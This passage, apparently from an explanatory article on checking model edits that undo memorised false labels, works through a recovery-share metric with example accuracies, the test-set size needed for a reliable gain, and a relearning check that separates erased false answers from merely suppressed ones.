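where each $A$ is accuracy on the new problems. If the noisy copy scores 60%, the clean copy 75%, the best random edit 63% and the targeted edit 70%, the share is 7/15, or 47%. The same calculation for Goodfire's curvature edit of an image model, with rank reduction in place of the random search, gives 38%.

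The test set also has to be large enough. If the targeted edit corrects the model's answers to 90 of 1,000 problems and makes 40 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. With 100 problems and the same proportions, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

Unlike the other four steps, the relearning check tests whether the edit erased the false answers or only suppressed them. If they return quickly, the edit only suppressed them. It may still have unlocked a real ability, but the gain would be fragile, as in some of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks, which lost their improved accuracy when training on the false labels continued.
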